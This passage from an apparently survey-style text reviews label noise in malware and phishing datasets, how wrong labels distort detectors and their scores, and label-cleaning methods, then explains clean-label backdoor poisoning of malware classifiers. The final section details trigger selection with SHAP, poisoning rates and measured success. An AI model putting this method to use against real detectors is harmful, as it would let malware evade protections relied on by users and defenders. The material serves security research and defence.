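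Even a correct family name may not last, because antivirus engines change their labels over time. Bai and colleagues cite a rescan of the older Drebin dataset in which about 19% of the family names differed from the originals. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* also found that the output of automatic naming tools changes when VirusTotal's results change.

Bai and colleagues then trained two family classifiers on each set of names and tested them against the published analyses. Both were right about 97% of the time when trained on names from the analyses, but only 60% of the time when trained on ClarAVy's names. They lost less on a score that ignores names and measures only whether files from the same family are grouped together, which fell from about 97% to 87%. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the naming, although the grouping also got worse.

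The pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. When the researchers replaced correct names at random, at ClarAVy's error rate and on the same apps, the classifiers still reached 88% and 92%, compared with 62% for ClarAVy's actual labels. Random errors are spread over many wrong names, so the correct name usually remains the most common one in each family. Real errors tend to repeat the same wrong name. For example, Kaspersky, AVClass2 and ClarAVy each labelled more than 150 AppLite apps as Hqwar, and a classifier trained on enough of those examples will learn to make the same error.

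## How much do wrong labels harm a detector and its reported scores?

Wrong labels in a training set can make a detector worse, and wrong labels in a test set make its reported score inaccurate. Most researchers split one collection into a training set and a test set, so both usually contain the same kinds of error, and the inaccurate score can then hide the damage to the detector.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

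Suppose a training set has 1,000 malicious files, 100 from each of ten families, and 200 of them are labeled "benign". If the errors fall evenly, about 80 files in each family still have the right label. With enough examples, a detector follows the majority and flags all ten families. If the antivirus engines missed two whole families instead, the detector learns that files from those families are harmless and misses a fifth of the malware, although the share of wrong labels is the same.

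Under class-dependent noise, a short formula gives the chance that an item carries the malicious label. Let p(x) be the true chance that an item with features x is malicious, α the share of malicious items recorded as benign, and β the share of benign items recorded as malicious. Then

P(labelled malicious | x) = (1 − α)p(x) + β(1 − p(x)) = β + (1 − α − β)p(x).

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula, for any number of classes, for the probability that an item receives a given label. With two classes, let p(x) be the probability that item x is malicious, α the share of malicious items labelled benign, and β the share of benign items labelled malicious. If α and β add up to less than 1, the probability of a malicious label rises with p(x), so a detector with enough data still ranks items in the right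 order, though its cut-off may be wrong. For example, if α is 40% and β is zero, a file that is 70% likely to be malicious has a 42% chance of being labelled malicious, and a detector that flags files at 50% will miss it unless the cut-off is lowered.

Under feature-dependent noise, α varies with x, and the ranking of files can change. Suppose the engines miss 60% of a new malware family. A file that certainly belongs to this family then has a 40% chance of being labelled malicious. It ranks below a file that has only a 50% chance of being malicious but is of a kind the engines always label correctly. No single cut-off can fix this, and more data of the same kind only reinforces the wrong ranking. The overall noise rate barely reflects the problem, because if the family makes up 2% of all malware, these errors affect only 1.2% of malicious files.

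Oyen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on a small neural network, using artificial data made up of points on a plane, each belonging to one of up to ten classes. Evenly spread errors did little harm below a tipping point of 50% with two classes and 90% with ten. Some errors that depended on a point's features lowered accuracy significantly at noise rates of only 10% or 20%. The most harmful errors were on the clearest examples of each class, the points farthest from the boundaries between classes.

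Haque and colleagues, who built the LAMDA dataset, cite this work in warning that Android apps with few distinctive features are likely to get wrong labels. But those apps lie near the decision boundary, where wrong labels did less damage in the experiment. A distinctive new malware family that every antivirus engine misses would be closer to the worst case.

Evenly spread errors still have a cost, which is that the detector needs more data. If the noise reverses each label with probability η, the difference between two detectors' apparent error rates shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. Diochnos uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample's average strays from the true value, to work out how many examples a learner needs. By that bound, the number needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. For choosing between detectors, 1,000 noisy labels are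 therefore worth roughly 1,000 × (1 − 2η)² clean ones:

| Share of labels reversed | Clean labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 640 |
| 20% | 360 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 45% | 10 |

A company with tens of millions of files can afford this loss more easily than a research group with a thousand.

### Experiments with realistic errors

Qing, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Quality Training Data Only?*, compared how random and realistic label errors affect detectors of malicious network traffic. The traffic is encrypted, so the detectors rely on features such as packet lengths. In the main experiments, each training set had 500 malicious and 500 normal flows (a flow is one exchange between two machines). The test flows came from later days, with ten normal flows for every malicious one.

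The researchers first reversed labels at random, at noise ratios from 20% to 45%. Even these random errors did a lot of damage. The existing methods' F1 scores varied by more than 0.3 on average across that range, excluding one method that scored below 0.2 throughout. Given the table above, this damage is unsurprising with so few examples.

They then imitated two mistakes that a network administrator might make. The first is labelling all traffic from one type of malware, such as ransomware, as normal because the administrator has no intelligence about it. The second is labelling normal traffic as malicious because it goes to an unfamiliar domain, which the researchers defined as one outside a list of the million most popular. They ran this test at noise ratios of 20%, 30% and 40%, mislabelling one malware type at a time.

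Most of the existing methods did worse than they had with random errors. The F1 score of one of them, ETA, fell by 30% on average. The researchers' own system, RAPIER, corrects labels before training. Its F1 score changed by less than 0.03 and averaged between 0.80 and 0.87 on the three datasets.

The 30% is a rough figure because ETA's results were already unstable. With random errors at a 30% noise ratio, its average scores on the three datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, with standard deviations of about 0.25. The study also reports only overall scores for this test. Recall for each malware type would show whether the detectors mainly missed the type labelled normal, as the theory predicts for concentrated errors. The scores also don't show which of the two mistakes did more harm, because both were present at once.

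Bai and colleagues, whose study is described in the previous section, made the most direct recent comparison for malware files. They found that real naming errors did far more damage than random ones at the same rate.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, produced wrong family names in a more natural way. They took 11,455 malicious Android apps from 74 families and obfuscated between 30% and 70% of them, which misleads the engines that supply the names. They estimate that this made 20% to 50% of the labels wrong. With 70% of the apps obfuscated, the macro-F1 score of an ordinary neural network fell from 0.66 to 0.44. (Macro-F1 is the average of the families' F1 scores, so a small family counts as much as a large one.)

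Obfuscation changes an app's features as well as its label, so the wrong names can't account for the whole drop. They probably account for much of it, though. Zhang and colleagues tested three feature sets designed to withstand obfuscation, which lost 18 to 22 points, and two ordinary sets, which lost 13 to 18. If distorted features had caused most of the damage, the resistant sets should have lost less. Training on the obfuscated apps with their correct names would separate the two effects.

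Some recent work still tests detectors only with simulated label errors. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) flips between 10% and 80% of the labels in a malware dataset. With two classes, rates above 50% reverse most of the labels, which is unlikely in a real dataset. The lower rates are realistic, but if the flips are random, a detector that withstands them could still fail when the same number of errors are concentrated in one malware family.

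Detectors also get worse as they age, which can be mistaken for the effect of label noise. Haque and colleagues trained a LightGBM detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed under 2% of the malware from the same period, but 51% of the malware from 2016 and 2017 and 64% of the malware from 2018 onwards. They attribute this decline more to changes in the apps than to label noise, based on the comparison by number of flags described in the previous section. That comparison is weak evidence about noise, because any malware mislabelled as benign was in every version of the dataset. Still, the decline is so steep that ageing probably explains most of it.

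### When the test labels are wrong too

In the example with ten families, suppose the same engines also label the test set, which again has 1,000 malicious files and the same pattern of errors. Suppose too that neither detector flags any harmless file. The results would be:

| | Errors spread evenly | Two families labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 1,000 | 800 |
| Real recall | 100% | 80% |
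| Measured recall | 100% | 100% |
| Measured precision | 80% | 100% |

The detector that misses two families gets a perfect score, while the one that catches everything appears to raise 200 false alarms. A larger test set from the same source would give the same result. Only labels obtained another way, such as by manual analysis or a much later scan, would reveal the missed families.

A disagreement between a detector and a label doesn't by itself show which is wrong. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a language model to audit email datasets, marking every label the model disagreed with at more than 91% confidence. The model marked 22% of the labels in a collection of phishing emails, 17% in the Enron spam collection and 1% in SpamAssassin. If it is right about the phishing emails, even a perfect detector would score at most 78% on them. If the labels are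 right, the model is confidently wrong about more than a fifth of those emails. The paper acknowledges that people would have to check the marked emails to find out.

### Small errors at low base rates

Suppose a test set has 100,000 web pages, of which 100 are phishing, and the labelling process wrongly marks 0.1% of the 99,900 legitimate pages as phishing. That adds about 100 wrong "phishing" labels to the 100 correct ones. A perfect detector flags only the 100 real phishing pages, so its measured recall is about 50%.

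The loss depends on the base rate. Dalton and colleagues give the general formula for precision in their paper on PhreshPhish:

precision = R·r / (R·r + F·(1 − r)),

where R is recall, F the false-positive rate and r the base rate. Labelling is a kind of detection too, so the formula also gives the share of "phishing" labels that are correct, which is the recall that a perfect detector will appear to have. With R at 100% and F at 0.1%, that share is 99.7% at a base rate of 24%, 91% at a base rate of 1%, and 33% at a base rate of 0.05%.

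Dalton and colleagues measured how the precision of four detectors changes with the base rate. They set each detector's cut-off so that it caught 90% of the phishing pages:

| Base rate | Linear model | Small neural network | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training on the dataset | GTE, a language model trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 90% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 60% | 61% | 79% | 86% |
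| 1% | 22% | 23% | 41% | 54% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 13% | 26% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

The lower base rate causes this fall, which would happen even with perfect labels. Solving the formula for F shows that GTE wrongly flagged about 0.75% of the legitimate pages at every base rate from 24% down to 0.5%. At the two lowest base rates the formula gives about 0.5%, probably because those figures are averages over hundreds of samples with few phishing pages in each. Qing and colleagues saw the same effect in network traffic. On one dataset, RAPIER's precision fell from 0.68 with ten normal flows per malicious flow to 0.49 with thirty.

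Labelling errors matter most at the bottom of the table, where they can easily outnumber the phishing pages. Dalton and colleagues lowered the base rate by keeping the benign pages and drawing fewer phishing pages, so any phishing pages mislabelled as benign all stay in the test set. Any legitimate pages mislabelled as phishing become rarer along with the rest of that class, so they don't cause the loss of recall in the first example.

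Suppose a test set has 100,000 pages labelled benign and 50 labelled phishing, a base rate of 0.05%, and 0.1% of the pages labelled benign are really phishing. That makes 100 hidden phishing pages, twice as many as the labelled ones. At 90% recall and 9% precision, GTE would flag 45 of the pages labelled phishing and about 460 labelled benign. If it also catches 90% of the hidden pages, 90 of its apparent false alarms are correct, and its real precision is 27%. At a base rate of 24%, the same 100 hidden pages would change its precision by only about 0.3 points.

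The 0.1% is an assumption, and PhreshPhish may contain far fewer hidden phishing pages. Their number can't be estimated from the audit of its benign class, which mainly checked for failed crawls. Testing a detector good enough for ordinary browsing would require extremely clean labels. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 0.05% and 90% recall, a detector can wrongly flag only about one legitimate page in 20,000. If even one "benign" page in 10,000 is really phishing, a detector that meets this standard will appear to fail it, because correctly flagging those pages will count as errors.

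## Can wrong labels be found and corrected?

The simplest way to correct antivirus labels is to wait and scan the files again. Krisiloff notes in *Measure Twice, Quarantine Once* that antivirus engines, unlike most crowds of labellers, reliably improve as vendors add signatures. In *MalWhiteout* (2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues rescanned 876,234 Google Play apps that at least one engine had flagged earlier. The share that no engine flagged rose from 21% in August 2019 to 34% in August 2021. Between those two scans, 132,245 apps lost all their flags, while only 19,006 went from no flags to at least one. If one flag is enough to label an app malicious, then most of the labels that changed went from "malicious" to "benign". But every app had started with a flag, so these figures provide little evidence about malware that all the engines miss at first.

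Waiting to rescan files keeps the newest threats out of the training data. If a team leaves 90 days between scans, as EMBER2024's builders did, its detector is trained without any malware from the last three months. Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations* (2024), simulated the effect of late labels. They sorted the Drebin apps by date, fed them to a detector in 250 batches of 500, and retrained it when the apps changed. They measured exposure, which counts a malicious app once for every batch period in which the detector misses it. When the labels came from a slow analysis system with a queue, exposure rose by about 50% on average.

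Botacin and Gomes also tried training on provisional labels from a faster classifier, then replacing them when the correct labels arrived. In their list of findings, this reduced exposure by about 30% on average, but the abstract describes a bigger gain, with the loss falling to 30% of its original value. By either figure, training on provisional labels was better than waiting for the correct ones.

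### Giving some engines more weight

Another approach makes better use of existing scans. A threshold rule counts every engine equally, although some are far more accurate than others. *Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) treats the true label as an unknown that influences each engine's verdict. Its method does not need anyone to supply correct labels. It starts from a rough guess at the labels and estimates how often each engine flags malicious and harmless files. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each file is malicious, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

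Suppose that 10% of files are malicious. Engine A flags 80% of the malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones, while engines B and C each flag 60% and 10%. A flag from A multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 80, and a flag from B or C multiplies them by 6. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by about 0.2 for A and 0.44 for B or C. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the results are:

| Engines that flag the file | Odds | Probability that it is malicious |
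|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1/9 × 80 × 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 1.76 | 64% |
| B and C, but not A | 1/9 × 0.2 × 6 × 6 ≈ 0.81 | 45% |

A threshold of two flags would give both files the opposite label.

Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the engines' errors are independent. If C copies B, the file that both flag has a 12% chance of being malicious, not 45%. Copying also distorts the estimated rates, because without known labels, engines that agree look accurate. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with nearly identical verdicts, and Krisiloff points out that VirusTotal's verdicts are public, so engines can learn from each other.

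Even so, weighting the engines' verdicts seems to work better than counting them. *Better Malware Ground Truth* tested a weighted model on 279,327 files that first appeared between January 2012 and June 2014. The model predicted labels derived from later evidence more accurately than any threshold rule. If that evidence came from later scans, the test measured how well the model predicts the engines' later verdicts, and it would not reveal malware that the engines never detect.

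### Confident learning on ten files

Other methods examine the files as well as the verdicts. They train a model on the doubtful labels and look for labels that don't fit what it has learned. Confident learning, a widely used method of this kind, needs only the recorded labels and a model that predicts probabilities.

The predictions have to be out-of-sample, which means that the model predicting a file's label has not trained on that file. The usual way to achieve this is to split the data into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and rotate. Suppose this gives the following predictions for ten files:

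| File | Recorded label | Predicted chance that it is malicious | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious | 95% | Malicious |
| 2 | Malicious | 90% | Malicious |
| 3 | Malicious | 85% | Malicious |
| 4 | Malicious | 80% | Malicious |
| 5 | Malicious | 10% | Benign |
| 6 | Benign | 5% | Benign |
| 7 | Benign | 10% | Benign |
| 8 | Benign | 15% | Benign |
| 9 | Benign | 40% | Neither |
| 10 | Benign | 90% | Malicious |

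The last column depends on a confidence threshold for each class. The threshold for "malicious" is the average predicted chance of being malicious among the files labelled malicious, (95 + 90 + 85 + 80 + 10)/5 = 72%. The threshold for "benign" is the average predicted chance of being benign among the files labelled benign, (95 + 90 + 85 + 60 + 10)/5 = 68%. Separate thresholds help when the model is generally less sure about one class. File 9 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count.

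The method counts one of the five files labelled malicious as benign. It counts only four of the five files labelled benign, one of them as malicious, which scales up to 1.25 of the five. It therefore estimates that about 2.25 of the ten labels are wrong, and it removes the most suspicious file in each class, files 5 and 10.

### MalWhiteout

Wang and colleagues adapted confident learning to Android malware. In a trial with two detectors and 10% of the labels reversed at random, 98% of the labels that both detectors contradicted were wrong, compared with 34% of those that only one contradicted. Their system, MalWhiteout, therefore combines three detectors, which examine an app's permissions and function calls, the structure of its code, and the connections between its functions. A simple model merges their predictions, and confident learning finds suspicious labels.

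MalWhiteout then checks who made each app. If more than two thirds of a developer's apps have the same label, it treats that label as correct for the rest. Finally, it reverses the labels it flags as wrong instead of deleting the apps. This keeps the dataset large, but each mistaken reversal makes a correct label wrong.

For the test, Wang and colleagues took 5,794 malicious apps from collections based on experts' reports and 5,800 apps that no engine had flagged in three scans. They first reversed labels at random, equally often in both classes. Separately, they labelled the apps with a threshold rule, which produced real VirusTotal errors:

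| Source of the wrong labels | Wrong before | Corrected | Correct labels reversed | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5% | 580 | 566 | 26 | 40 |
| Random, 10% | 1,160 | 1,130 | 42 | 72 |
| Random, 30% | 3,480 | 3,142 | 260 | 598 |
| VirusTotal, threshold of 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| VirusTotal, threshold of 5 | 50 | 46 | 12 | 16 |
| VirusTotal, threshold of 10 | 137 | 120 | 27 | 44 |
| VirusTotal, threshold of 20 | 643 | 417 | 44 | 270 |

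MalWhiteout did worse on the real errors, missing 226 of the 643 produced by a threshold of 20 but only 14 of the 580 in the 5% random test. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because there were few real errors and all fell in one class. The small number can't be the whole explanation, since there were slightly more real errors than random ones in this comparison. Concentration in one class may explain part of the gap. Malware with few flags also tends to resemble benign apps, as Haque and colleagues found, so the detectors and the engines are likely to misclassify some of the same apps.

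One-sided errors are probably the more realistic case. *Android Malware Detection with Weak Ground Truth Data* (2017) argues that a "malicious" label is much more precise than a "benign" one, because apps that seem harmless may later turn out to be malicious. But even the VirusTotal test leaves out the hardest cases, since its malware had already appeared in experts' reports and its benign apps had never caused a false alarm.

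Cleaning the training data improved detectors. When 10% of the training labels were reversed at random, MalWhiteout raised the F1 score of one detector, CSBD, from 86.1% to 92.8%, compared with 95.4% on correct labels. The other two detectors gained less than two points each. Wang and colleagues report no such test with VirusTotal's own errors.

### Differential Training

*Differential Training* (Xu, Li and Deng, 2021) describes an earlier method based on how a model learns each label. During training, the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded label. It usually falls faster for a correct label, because the model learns the same pattern from many similar apps but has to memorise a wrong label separately.

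Xu and colleagues train two identical neural networks, one on the whole dataset and one on a small random sample of it. After every round of training, they record each sampled app's loss in both networks. The two records together separate correct from wrong labels better than either does alone. Thirteen outlier-detection programs then vote on which apps have abnormal records, and the method reverses the label of each of those apps with a probability of one half. It draws a new sample and repeats the process until its estimate of the noise rate settles.

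They tested the method on three Android datasets, named after the detectors they used, with about 10% of the training labels reversed at random:

| Dataset | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after | F1 before cleaning | F1 after cleaning | F1 with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 5,614 | 711 | 89.0% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Drebin | 10,321 | 1,805 | 73.2% | 84.4% | 93.3% |
| DeepRefiner | 8,835 | 3,118 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 93.6% |

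The process took between 55 and 102 hours on a desktop computer. The results are impressive, but before adding the errors, Xu and colleagues removed the apps whose VirusTotal labels had changed over time. These made up more than a tenth of the apps in the SDAC dataset. Apps with disputed verdicts are the most likely to have wrong labels in practice, so the test left out much of the real problem.

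Wang and colleagues later ran Differential Training on their own collection. It still reduced random errors, from 1,160 to 527 at a noise rate of 10%. With VirusTotal's errors, it left more wrong labels than it started with at every threshold:

| VirusTotal threshold | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 261 |
| 5 | 50 | 308 |
| 10 | 137 | 414 |
| 20 | 643 | 765 |

The makers of a competing system ran this test, on a much smaller dataset than the originals, but the way Differential Training estimates noise plausibly explains the result. It takes the network's error rate in cross-validation as the share of wrong labels, so it counts the network's own mistakes as label noise. With a network that is 97% accurate on perfectly labelled data, it would estimate that 3% of the labels were wrong, or about 350 of Wang and colleagues' 11,594 apps. In the VirusTotal tests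 it reversed between 257 and 369 correct labels, however many wrong ones there were.

### Malware that the engines overlook

Confident learning can find a wrong label only if the model's prediction differs from it, which is unlikely when the engines have missed a whole malware variant. Li and colleagues built MalCleanse for such cases. It estimates the model's uncertainty about each app and treats apps with unusually high uncertainty as mislabelled.

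When 40.61% of the labels were wrong, MalCleanse found the errors with an F1 score of 80.32% and reduced the noise by about 25.25%. Given that F1 score, the reduction is probably in percentage points, which would leave about 15% of the labels wrong. MalCleanse's F1 score was 40.9% higher than MalWhiteout's, so MalWhiteout scored about 57%, or about 39% if the difference is also in percentage points. MalWhiteout scored above 91% on random errors. An earlier conference abstract by Li and colleagues reports an average F1 score of only 62.14% for MalCleanse at the same noise rate, so the size of its advantage over MalWhiteout is uncertain.

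The noise rate in that experiment is also very high, which makes it easier for a filter to achieve high precision. If MalCleanse's precision and recall were both about 80%, it mistakenly flagged roughly 14% of the correctly labelled apps. With the same error rates and only 5% of the labels wrong, more than three quarters of its flags would be mistaken.

### New or mislabelled?

All these filters assume that a label is probably wrong if it doesn't fit what the model has learned. But an unusual file with a correct label can get the same prediction as a mislabelled file. File 5 in the ten-file example, labelled malicious but with a predicted chance of only 10%, could be a harmless program that the engines flagged by mistake. It could also be the only example of a new malware family, which the model would not have seen in training. File 10 could be malware that the engines missed, or a legitimate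 program with unusually heavy obfuscation.

Deleting such files can do harm that the share of wrong labels doesn't measure. Suppose 10,000 files are labelled malicious, of which 100 are harmless and 200 belong to a new family. A filter that removes 90 of the harmless files and 120 from the new family cuts the share of wrong labels from 1% to 0.1%, but it also removes most of the examples of the new family. If the builder cleans the test set in the same way, the test score will barely reflect that loss.

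The share of a filter's corrections that are wrong varies widely. For MalWhiteout, 4% were wrong with 10% random noise, but 21% were wrong with VirusTotal's errors at a threshold of 5. For Differential Training on the DeepRefiner dataset, 22% were wrong even with random noise. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues break these mistakes down by family or age, so we don't know how many involved new malware or unusual legitimate apps.

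Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested label correction on Android family names with a system called RoMaC, which hides the 10% of labels with the highest loss and uses the model's predictions as new labels. They found that models often assign apps from rare families to large ones, even when the system accepts only predictions with at least 95% confidence. RoMaC therefore gives its predictions for rare families a tenth of the usual weight in training.

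RoMaC improved the results, but perhaps not mainly by correcting labels. With one set of features, it raised the macro-F1 score from 0.44 to 0.53 when 70% of the apps were obfuscated, and from 0.66 to 0.79 without the added obfuscation. The gain was larger without this extra noise with all five feature sets that Zhang and colleagues tried, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from RoMaC's better handling of rare families.

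RAPIER, the traffic system from Qing and colleagues, instead starts by labelling the most typical traffic normal and the most unusual traffic malicious, on the assumption that normal behaviour tends to be more uniform. This protects new malware from being relabelled as harmless, but rare legitimate traffic may be labelled malicious. On data from a security company, RAPIER reduced the share of wrong labels from between 20% and 45% to under 4.3%. The assumption evidently suited that data, but it might not suit a network with a lot of specialised software.

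The largest test on naturally occurring errors, *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026), used 870,514 apps labelled by whether they had disappeared from the store. That label is a poor guide to whether an app broke the rules, since developers also withdraw their own apps. Three filters flagged apps that were unusual for their class, apps whose nearest neighbours had the opposite label, and apps whose label differed from a classifier's prediction. Removing the flagged apps never improved the prediction model, and removing more of them made it perform worse.

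That doesn't prove the flagged labels were correct. The test labels came from the same source, so a model that had learned the real rule better could still have scored worse. There is also some evidence that the filters found real errors. Among removed apps that VirusTotal and another scanner confirmed as malicious, flagged apps were as little as 0.43 times as common as expected, but unusual malware that the scanners miss would produce the same pattern. Among apps still in the store, Dobles Montalvan and colleagues found no such sign of errors after allowing for the apps' age.

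Labels can be checked for consistency without using a model to judge which ones are plausible. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, group files so similar that they almost certainly belong to the same family. If a labelling tool assigns three of five such files to one family and two to another, at most three of the five labels can be right. Across a dataset, and allowing for mistakes in the grouping, this gives an upper limit on the tool's accuracy without any known labels. The check doesn't flag a family merely because it is new. However, it can't detect an error that affects every file in a group, such as when all the antivirus engines miss a variant.

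The safest way to use a filter on individual files is to have it select which ones a person should examine. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes that every detected error then gets the right label, while acknowledging that relabelling can fail or add new errors. Manual review, which Dalton and colleagues used to clean phishing pages, makes that assumption more reasonable. In MalWhiteout's test at a threshold of 20, an analyst would have had to examine 461 of the 11,594 apps. If the analyst judged them all correctly, this would fix 417 wrong labels and leave the 44 correct ones unchanged, but the 226 errors that the filter missed would remain.

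## How can an attacker plant a backdoor without controlling the labels?

An attacker can submit harmless programs to VirusTotal and expect the engines to label them benign. In the attack that Severi and colleagues describe, these programs all carry the same chosen pattern, the trigger. A detector trained on enough of them learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware, and the detector classifies it as benign. Because the planted files are correctly labelled, filters that look for wrong labels are unlikely to find the backdoor.

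### A classifier with three features

Suppose a training set has 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, and a detector uses three features: whether the file's code is scrambled, whether it lacks a digital signature, and whether it has a rare property that doesn't affect what the program does. The attacker uses the rare property as the trigger.

A simple linear classifier gives each feature a weight equal to the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in malware to its frequency in benign files. It adds the weights of the features a file has and flags the file if the total is above zero. If either of the first two features is absent, it subtracts that feature's weight, but the absence of the trigger barely changes the total.

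At first, five files in each class have the rare property by chance. The attacker then supplies 100 of the 5,000 benign files, a poisoning rate of 1% of the whole dataset. They are ordinary harmless programs, except that they all carry the trigger.

| Feature | Share of malware | Share of benign files | Weight before poisoning | Weight after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled code | 80% | 20% | +2 | +2 |
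| No digital signature | 67% | 33% | +1 | +1 |
| The trigger | 0.1% | 0.1% before, 2.1% after | 0 | −4.4 |

Unsigned malware with scrambled code scores 3, meaning odds of 8 to 1 that it is malicious. The poisoned classifier still gives it that score without the trigger, but if the attacker adds the trigger, the score falls to −1.4 and the classifier lets the malware through. Results on an ordinary test set hardly change, because only one malicious file in a thousand has the trigger. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that this is why accuracy on clean test files can't reveal a backdoor.

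The attack works here because the property is rare. If 500 files in each class already had it, adding 100 more benign files with it would lower its weight only to about −0.3, and the malware would still score 2.7. *Density Boosts Everything* identifies rare feature values like this as one of the basic reasons malware detectors are vulnerable to poisoning.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a more general result for linear classifiers. If ordinary data leave some direction in the feature space unused, an attacker can put a backdoor there without changing how the model classifies ordinary examples. Success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training set, which can be tiny. However, the proof assumes that the attacker mislabels the poisoned examples.

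When the labels are correct, the attack is harder than the three-feature example suggests. The classifier in that example counts every file equally, whereas many models learn mostly from the files they get wrong. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAMP* that a detector is unlikely to learn the trigger from a benign file it already recognises as benign. A benign file that looks like malware is more useful to the attacker, because the trigger helps the detector label it correctly.

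### Choosing the trigger by feature importance

Severi and colleagues' attacker cannot control the labels or the training process, but the strongest version knows the detector's features, model and training data.

The detectors have hundreds or thousands of features, so the attacker has to decide which ones to use. Severi and colleagues choose them using SHAP, a standard method for explaining predictions. SHAP divides a file's score among its features, giving positive values to those that push it towards "malicious" and negative values to those that push it towards "benign". Adding up these values over many files shows which features influence the detector most and where its evidence is weak enough that a modest number of poisoned files could outweigh it.

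This leads to two kinds of trigger. One combines influential features with values that are rare or only weakly associated with either class. The other copies a combination that already occurs in many benign files. The second kind blends in better, but the attacker's files have less influence on the model because many other files contain the same combination.

The main experiments used EMBER, with 600,000 labelled Windows files for training, half of them malicious. One detector was a LightGBM model and the other a neural network. The researchers also attacked a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained on 10,000 PDF files from Contagio, and a linear classifier trained on the Drebin Android apps. They measured success only on malware that the clean detector had caught:

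| Detector | Features in the trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, Windows | 8, freely chosen | 0.25% | 69% |
| LightGBM, Windows | 8, freely chosen | 1% | 97% |
| LightGBM, Windows | 16, freely chosen | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| Neural network, Windows | 32, freely chosen | 1% | 95% |
| Random forest, PDF | 30, editable in real files | 1.5% | 79% |
| Linear classifier, Android | 30, editable in real apps | 2% | 57% |

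In the second row, the poisoned LightGBM model was still 98.6% accurate on clean files, and its false-positive rate rose only from 1.12% to 1.16%. At least 40 engines had flagged each malicious file in EMBER, so the trigger evidently outweighed a lot of other evidence that the files were malware.

Adding more poisoned files didn't always make the attack more successful. With one method of choosing a 16-feature trigger, the success rate against the neural network fell from 79% with 3,000 poisoned files to 63% with 6,000 and 46% with 12,000. A result from one number of poisoned files therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the attack would work with more or fewer.

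The attacker doesn't need the detector to compute the importance scores. A trigger designed on the neural network lowered LightGBM's detection of triggered malware by about 82 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate. An attacker with only a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai, 2020) reports a similar attack on EMBER that protects only malware carrying an implanted trigger. Depending on the amount of poison, the attack reduced detection of that malware from 99.23% to as little as 0%.

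### When the files have to work

Most of the results on Windows files come from changing the numbers that represent a file, which is much easier than changing the file. Of EMBER's 2,351 features, 2,316 are produced by hashing, which makes it very hard to alter a program so that they take chosen values. Some of the remaining 35 can't be changed without affecting other features. Severi and colleagues found 17 that they could set independently in real programs.

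The researchers describe the resulting loss of effectiveness as slight, but it looks large in some of their results. At a 1% poisoning rate, attacks on LightGBM models through the 17 features succeeded 41% to 44% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the values, compared with over 99.9% for 16 freely chosen features. In another test, an attacker who could only query the model reached 55%. The trigger that blends in with benign files succeeded 17% of the time. According to the researchers, doubling the poisoning rate to 2% made up much of the loss.

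The weakest attacker tested had the 17 features, a substitute model, a fifth of the training data and the blending trigger. The attack lowered detection of triggered malware by about 11% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 40% at 4%.

Severi and colleagues also put the triggers into 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran them in an isolated environment. For the LightGBM trigger, they could modify 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still behaved harmlessly, and two antivirus products flagged none of them. Of the 100 malicious programs, 93 behaved maliciously before the change but only 47 did afterwards, because the tool couldn't modify some files and others stopped working as before.

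If about half of existing malware can carry the trigger, and 44% of that half evades the detector, the backdoor works for about 22% of existing malware. This estimate assumes the two figures are independent. It is probably too low for attackers who write their own malware, since they can design it around the trigger from the start.

### Protecting only one's own malware

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) look for a trigger that makes a detector classify an attacker's own malware family as benign but still flag other malware carrying the same trigger. They reason that malware authors have little interest in protecting other people's malware, and that a narrower backdoor should leave fewer traces in the model.

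The three-feature classifier shows roughly how this is possible. A trigger weight of −2 would let through signed malware with scrambled code, which scores 1, but not unsigned malware with scrambled code, which scores 3. A neural network can learn more specific combinations, so that the trigger counts as a benign sign only when it appears with characteristics that the family shares.

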